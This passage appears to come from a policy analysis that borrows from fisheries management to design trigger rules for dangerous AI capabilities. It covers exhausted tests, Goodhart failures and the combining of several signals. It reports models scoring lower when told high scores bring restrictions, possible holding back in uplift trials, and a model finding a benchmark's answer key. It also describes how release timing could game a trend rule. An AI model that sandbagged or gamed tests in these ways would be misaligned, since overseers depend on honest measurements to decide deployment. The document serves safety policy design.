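With steady growth, the level rule works as intended. The safeguards are ready in month 12, six months before the developer has a dangerous model to release. The trend rule never requires action, because nothing unusual happens on the way to 40 hours.

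After the jump, all three rules require action at the same review, but the dangerous model already exists. The developer can still act before release if it tests the model first and holds it back for three months while it builds safeguards. This delay would not protect against theft of the weights or the model escaping during internal use.

To have safeguards ready before such a jump, the developer would need a much lower trigger. If it allowed three doublings between reviews, 0.75 while it builds safeguards and one for error, the trigger would be about 1.5 hours, less than half the horizon METR measured for GPT-5. Testing more often, including during training, would be less drastic. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises a policy of retesting when the developer notices a material increase in performance, because by then the jump may be too large for its safeguards.

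The trend rule is most useful when a jump starts from a low level. If the horizon goes from 0.7 to 5.6 hours between reviews, only the trend rule requires action, and another eightfold jump would bring the horizon to 45 hours. But the rule's usefulness depends heavily on the pace that triggers it. Anterola and colleagues propose that all companies treat progress at five times the baseline pace for at least three months as a shared minimum threshold, which they consider equivalent to doubling the pace for a year because both add a year's worth of extra progress. In this example, three doublings in three months is only four times the normal pace, so a fivefold rule would not require action even after the jump to 45 hours. By their calculation, Claude Mythos Preview represented about 2.7 times Anthropic's baseline pace.

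On the stuck path, both the level rule and the trend rule fail completely. Fisheries scientists call an index hyperstable if it stays high while the stock shrinks. *Evaluating the sustainability of a de facto harvest strategy* (2023) reports this fault in the index for British Columbia's spot prawns and warns that it gives managers too optimistic a view. An exhausted AI test has the same effect because the reading stays low while ability rises.

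The precautionary default works on this path only if somebody admits that the tests are exhausted. METR did so when it reported the horizon of Mythos Preview as "at least" 16 hours. If a developer instead reported 5 hours as an ordinary result, it could release a 45-hour model under any of the three rules. But if progress had really stopped at 5 hours, the default would require the developer to maintain unnecessary safeguards until someone wrote harder tests.

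A regulator could get most of the benefit by adding one clause to the level rule that counts an exhausted test as a reading above the trigger. The combined rule would require action on all three paths, and people could agree on it without agreeing on which path is most likely.

### When a signal becomes a target

Fish don't know that a survey affects the quota. Fish populations can evolve under heavy fishing, as *Evolutionary impact assessment* discusses, but this takes generations and isn't an attempt to mislead anyone. Developers, by contrast, know which readings would delay a release, and models may have that information too. Bengio and colleagues cite experiments in which models scored lower than usual on capability tests when told that high scores would lead to restrictions.

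Even a reassuring result is hard to interpret if the model may have recognised the trial and held back. Anterola and colleagues describe a series of Anthropic trials in which Claude Opus 4.5 improved experts' scores on a biological task by a factor of 1.97, just below the factor of 2 that Anthropic treated as a warning. The company then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. In such small trials the difference may well be due to chance, but a model that held back could produce the same result.

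The general problem is called Goodhart's law, after an economist who noticed that statistical patterns in monetary policy tended to collapse once governments used them for control. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) applies the law to AI benchmarks, arguing that once developers optimise for a benchmark, the score increasingly measures the optimisation. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites Manheim and Garrabrant's classification of four ways this can happen, which they call regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

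Regressional failure can happen without bad intent. In the earlier example of a laboratory-knowledge test, the trigger was just below 60 points and the measurement error was 5 points. Suppose a developer trains ten versions of a model, all with a true score of 62, and releases the one with the lowest reading. That reading will be about 54 on average, so the released model usually passes even though every version should have failed.

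Extremal failure occurs when people rely on a pattern outside the range where they observed it, for example by applying a compute trend from ordinary training to models with much more reinforcement learning. Causal failure occurs when changing the signal doesn't change the danger. For example, a developer can distill a model from a larger one, which reduces its training compute without making it much less capable. Adversarial failure occurs when someone deliberately games the signal. Under Anterola and colleagues' trend rule, a company that gained 30 points on the capability index in four months would be moving at 5.5 times the baseline pace. Releasing the model a month later would reduce this to 4.4 times, below the threshold, and the company could still use the model internally during that month. Anterola and colleagues suggest dating models by when they became available inside the company,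 and using outside audits if necessary.

Better tests may not always solve the problem. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes between a model that puts its effort into whatever the tests measure and one capable enough to damage the tests themselves. Testers can respond to the first kind by measuring more, but the paper conjectures that the second might degrade the tests faster than people can improve them. Claude Opus 4.6's discovery of a benchmark's answer key suggests that this worry is realistic.

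If a signal becomes less informative, the margin should grow. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) works this out for a company deciding whether a better test score justifies an update to a language-model product. In its main example, the company should release the update only if the score improves by at least 2.94 percentage points. Halving the noise in the test lowers this threshold to 2.36 points, and a closer link between the test and real results lowers it to 1.85. As that link disappears, the required improvement grows without limit, so no score is good enough. For a dangerous capability, this amounts to the precautionary default that a good test result can't justify deployment when the test no longer tracks danger.

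Regulators need a way to notice when a signal is becoming less reliable. CCSBT sets quotas with its formula but checks the stock with a separate assessment. An independent body could similarly keep a set of secret tests and use them only to check whether the main signal still tracks ability. If the results diverged, the body would review the rule and not directly make a decision about any one model, so developers would have less reason to optimise for the secret tests. Bessell-Browne and colleagues describe similar "breakout" rules in fisheries, under which an unexpected change in an indicator leads to more frequent assessments or a full review.

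### Whether several signals are better than one

A rule can also use several signals at once, as the tuna formula does. Suppose each of three signals catches 60% of dangerous models and gives a false alarm for 10% of safe ones, and their errors are independent:

| Act when | Dangerous models caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Any one signal reaches its trigger | 94% | 27% |
| At least two do | 65% | 3% |
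| All three do | 22% | 0.1% |

Acting on any one of several signals catches far more dangerous models than relying on a single signal, but it also brings many more false alarms. Requiring two signals catches slightly more dangerous models than relying on one, with slightly fewer false alarms.

The improvement is much smaller if the signals fail together. Suppose 30% of dangerous models hold back on every test, and each signal still catches 60% of dangerous models overall. Acting when at least one of the three signals gives a warning then catches about 70% of dangerous models, compared with 94% if the signals fail independently. Three benchmarks that a model can recognise as tests are therefore much less useful than three signals with different weaknesses. Underperforming on tests doesn't hide a model's training compute, for example, and incidents happen outside the tests.

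A second signal may also add little, and is worth collecting only if it would change the decision. Montealegre-Mora and colleagues gave their computer the average weight of the fish as well as the size of the stock. This helped when the goal was to catch large trophy fish, but not when it was to maximise the total catch or keep it steady.

Combining signals into one index, as Epoch AI does, solves part of the saturation problem, but an average can hide an important result. If a model's score rises sharply on virology and falls slightly on nine other tests, the index may hardly move. Ziosi and colleagues say it is unclear how to combine test results, usage data, incident reports and uplift studies into one estimate of risk, or whether a single unacceptable risk should make a model unacceptable overall.

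A regulator can use several signals without solving that problem. It could require inexpensive steps, such as extra tests and complete logging, when any one signal reaches its trigger, and require the developer to delay release when two do. If the signals' errors are independent, the developer would take the inexpensive steps for 94% of dangerous models and delay only 3% of safe ones. An exhausted test should count as a signal that has reached its trigger, for the same reason as on the stuck path.
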